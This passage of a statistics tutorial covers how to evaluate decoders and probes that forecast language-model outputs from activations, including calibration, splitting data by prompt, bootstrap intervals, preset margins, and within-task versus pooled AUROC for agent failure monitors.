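The activation's contribution is the difference between the text-only reader and the reader with both inputs, 1.054 − 0.932 = 0.122 bits. The text-only reader was 0.132 bits above the limit, so adding the activation closed nearly all of that gap. The gain is 18% of the predictable information, but it doesn't change which animal any forecaster would name, so whether it is large depends on the use.

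The overconfident decoder names the right animal as often as the other decoders do. But it loses 6.64 bits on each of the 20% of stories that feature one of the other two animals, and these losses cancel about two-thirds of what it could have gained.

#### Does the activation add information or confidence?

The 0.122 bits also need to be checked for miscalibration. The text-only reader assigns 60% to its top animal, which appears in 80% of the stories, so the reader is underconfident. Temperature scaling with β = 1.89 turns its 0.6/0.2/0.2 into 0.8/0.1/0.1 and lowers its loss to 0.922 bits. Other values of β do the same for both decoders and for the reader with both inputs, so after recalibration the activation no longer lowers the loss.

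In this example, the activation improved the scaling of the probabilities but gave the reader no new information about the prompts. By contrast, a well-calibrated reader that confused the prompts and gave its top choice 60% would be right only 60% of the time and lose 1.371 bits, which no rescaling could reduce. Real prompts usually produce both kinds of error, so it's best to report the difference before and after recalibration.

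Strong decoders often add little to a baseline. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, predicted whether a model's answer was wrong from its hidden states, from a combined baseline of text and output probabilities, and from both. One task asked for identifiers from a cybersecurity catalogue, and the other was multiple choice. The hidden states alone predicted errors better on the identifier task, but adding them to the baseline raised AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.004 there, compared with 0.029 to 0.060 on multiple choice. For one model, the identifiers themselves predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.983. When the multiple-choice baseline for the other model also included the full response, the gain from hidden states fell from 0.060 to 0.039.

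### From three prompts to an experiment

Three prompts are enough to show the arithmetic, but an experiment needs more. A decoder trained on all three has no new prompt to be tested on, and three prompts give almost no information about how much results vary between prompts. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) had this problem because it used only three or four sentence templates. It reports intervals computed by resampling templates alongside intervals computed by resampling individual items, and treats neither as the sole estimate.

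Suppose the researcher writes 1,000 different prompts, a third favouring each animal, and uses 600 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for the final test.

#### Why to split by prompt

All rollouts from the same prompt share the activation at the prompt's end. If the researcher split the rollouts at random instead, a decoder could work as a lookup table, storing how often each animal appeared with each activation in training and repeating those frequencies at test time. With 20 training rollouts per prompt, and one added to each count, such a table would have a loss of about 0.98 bits on further rollouts from the same prompts and would appear to recover 92% of the predictable information. On new prompts, it would have no stored frequencies and could only forecast the base rate.

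Splitting by token position has the same flaw, since neighbouring positions have similar activations and similar odds. Rewordings of one prompt should also stay on the same side of the split.

The right unit for splitting the data depends on where the researcher takes the activation. Jung and colleagues gave each model a single prompt, "Write a long story", and took activations at the ends of events within the stories. The stories had diverged by then, so the team could split each model's 500 stories into 300 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing, keeping all the activations from a story in the same set. Activations taken at the end of the prompt would have been identical for all 500 stories. Because the design uses only one prompt, it also can't show whether the results hold for others.

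#### Choosing the layer and the decoder

The validation prompts are for choosing the layer, decoder size and recalibration. Choosing them on the test prompts could inflate the result. Suppose 40 settings are equally good and their measured gains have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.015 bits. The setting with the highest measured gain would then appear about 0.03 bits better than it is, a quarter of the 0.122 bits in the example. The real bias is smaller because errors at neighbouring layers are correlated.

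He and Jiralerspong used 1,000 validation prompts to choose layer 18 of Qwen3.5-9B, which explained 75.8% of the variance in the average answer activation, compared with 73.9% for layer 17. They then tested on 3,000 other prompts. Li, Ma and Wang instead decided in advance to use the layer 70% of the way through each model. This loses some performance if another layer is better, but the result depends less on chance.

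The test set should also be used only once. *Before the Choice* registered its probe and its criterion for success in advance, then scored the probe once on sealed data. The probe was meant to identify paths that a model had not chosen. It was right on 2% of 293 pairs, against 19.5% for a baseline given the text and the model's choice. The paper reports this as a failure of that probe and does not conclude that the model lacks the information.

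### Intervals from resampling prompts

The test set has 200 prompts with 20 rollouts each, or 4,000 stories. To find out how far the gain of 0.122 bits might be off, the researcher can use a bootstrap:

1. Draw 200 prompts at random from the 200 test prompts, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all 20 rollouts of every prompt drawn, and recompute the difference between the two readers' losses on them.
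3. Repeat this a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) uses this procedure with 100 prompts, 100 rollouts from each and 2,000 repetitions.

Resampling the 4,000 stories individually would give an interval that is too narrow. In the example, the second reader's advantage on a story is 0.322 bits if the favourite appears and −0.678 bits if it doesn't, which is a standard deviation of 0.4 bits within a prompt. Real prompts would also differ from one another in their average gain, say with a standard deviation of 0.2 bits. The standard error is then

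√(0.2²/200 + 0.4²/4,000) = 0.015 bits

and the 95% interval runs from 0.092 to 0.152 bits. Treating the stories as independent gives a standard error of 0.007 and an interval from 0.108 to 0.136. The correct interval is wider by a factor of √(1 + (R−1)ρ), where R is the number of rollouts per prompt and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between prompts. With R = 20 and ρ = 0.2, this is 2.2.

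The factor is smaller when the groups are small. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares language models on research ideas, resampling whole contexts of six comparisons each widened the intervals by 11% to 27%.

Bootstrapping the test prompts captures only some of the uncertainty. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) resamples questions but keeps its trained predictors fixed, and notes that the result therefore covers variation between questions but not variation from retraining. Training both readers several times with different random seeds would show how much retraining changes the result. The number of usable prompts can also shrink unnoticed at longer horizons. In Jung and colleagues' data, only 5 to 12 stories per model were long enough to be used at the most distant horizon tested.

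### The smallest gain that counts

With enough prompts, even a gain of 0.001 bits would be statistically reliable, so the researcher should decide before the test how large a gain must be to matter. The Qwen3 study of failed reasoning, for example, used a preset margin of 0.05 in AUROC.

The example passes if the researcher has set the minimum at 0.05 bits, because the whole interval lies above it, but fails at 0.1 bits, because the interval starts at 0.092. With the narrower interval from resampling stories, it would have wrongly passed at 0.1 bits. If the estimate stayed at 0.122, the researcher would need about 380 test prompts to get the whole interval above 0.1 bits.

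A minimum chosen after seeing the results is less convincing, because it is easy to pick one that gives the desired conclusion. *PRISM* (2026) tests whether two ways of steering a model have equivalent effects, using a margin of seven percentage points that a reviewer suggested after the main results were known. All five comparisons fell within the margin, and the paper rightly labels the analysis exploratory.

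Suppose the measured gain had been 0.01 bits, with the same standard error of 0.015. The interval would include zero, but this wouldn't show that the activation adds nothing. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) recommends reporting the tightest bound that the data support. Here the one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.01 + 1.645 × 0.015, or about 0.035 bits. Gains above that are unlikely, but a gain of 0.03 bits is still possible.

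### Differences between prompts and between runs

Many studies report AUROC instead of log loss. In the three-prompt example, the true probabilities have an AUROC of 0.85 for separating fox stories from the others, with tied forecasts counting half. All the other forecasters in the table except the base rate have the same AUROC, since it depends only on the ranking.

The decoder can't distinguish the runs of a single prompt that will produce a fox from those that won't, because they all share one activation and so receive the same forecast. Its AUROC within a prompt is therefore exactly 0.5, and the overall AUROC of 0.85 comes entirely from ranking the fox prompt above the other two.

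*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (October 2026) shows how much this matters for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps. The AUROCs reported for monitors that predict whether an agent will fail are often 0.85 to 0.94. The paper's first example is two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores what happens in a run and scores it by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but 0.5 within each task.

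The pooled score is a weighted average:

AUROC(pooled) = w × AUROC(within tasks) + (1 − w) × AUROC(between tasks)

where w is the share of success–failure pairs in which both runs are of the same task by the same model. With two tasks, w is 18%. In the large collections where the study reports it, w is below 0.07%, so the pooled score says almost nothing about whether a monitor can tell a good run from a bad one. On 80,036 runs of a coding agent, a predictor that knew only how often the other runs of the same task had failed reached 0.945.

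The study then looked for information about individual runs. EarlyEval, a released monitor, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had acted. Its AUROC within tasks was exactly 0.5, because runs of the same task are still identical at that point. The study's linear probes used hidden states from early turns of two models that had attempted 500 coding tasks ten times each. Their average AUROC within tasks was 0.513 for one model and 0.509 for the other. The same hidden states identified the code repository almost perfectly, which helps explain how probes can do well on pooled data.

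The hidden states may still contain some information about a run despite these results. For the first model, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an AUROC of 0.554, so a strong early signal is unlikely, but the study could have missed one of around 0.53. Signals in the agents' visible behaviour also grew stronger with time. On a fixed set of coding-agent runs, the AUROC within tasks rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

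*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. A hidden-state probe applied after four tokens of an answer predicted whether the answer would be correct with a pooled AUROC of 0.849. Within the 22 problems that had enough correct and incorrect answers, its AUROC was 0.496. A probe trained to find differences within problems reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. Bulut also notes that when a study has only one run per problem, w is zero, and no analysis of its pooled AUROC can show how well a probe separates correct from incorrect runs of the same problem.

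Forecasting differences between prompts can still be useful, for example to an operator who wants to know which prompts carry a high risk of harmful answers. In a simulation from the agent study, choosing tasks by their difficulty solved up to 3.5 times as many tasks within a fixed budget as taking them in turn. Stopping unpromising runs early, by contrast, helped only when the AUROC within tasks reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget, whereas the early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55.

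What a score measures depends on the reference forecast, as it does for the pooled weather forecasts that Hamill and Juras criticise. For story prompts, a decoder's gain over the overall base rate measures how well it separates prompts. Its gain over each prompt's own odds measures how well it separates runs of the same prompt, and this gain cannot be positive on average at the end of the prompt.

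To forecast individual runs, a researcher has to take the activation after the model has sampled some tokens and compare runs of the same prompt. The researcher must then also give those tokens to the text-only reader.

### Checking a published claim

The table lists what to look for in a paper that reports a decoder's forecasts.

| Question | What the paper should state | What remains unknown otherwise |
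|---|---|---|
| What was sampled? | The prompts, the outcome, the position of the activation, the sampling settings and the number of rollouts per prompt | Whether the decoder forecasts the model's odds, a single greedy answer or text by another author |
| Which score? | Log loss or another strictly proper score, alongside any accuracy or AUROC | Whether the probabilities are right; 0.60 and 0.98 for the favourite give the same accuracy |
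| Which limit? | The entropy that remains once the prompt is known, corrected for small samples | Whether the remaining loss is the decoder's error or the model's randomness |
| Which baseline? | A text-only reader of similar capacity, trained on the same prompts and recalibrated | Whether the activation added anything to the text |
| Which comparison? | Separate scores between prompts and within them, with data split and resampled by prompt | Whether the result holds for new prompts, and whether the decoder can single out a run |
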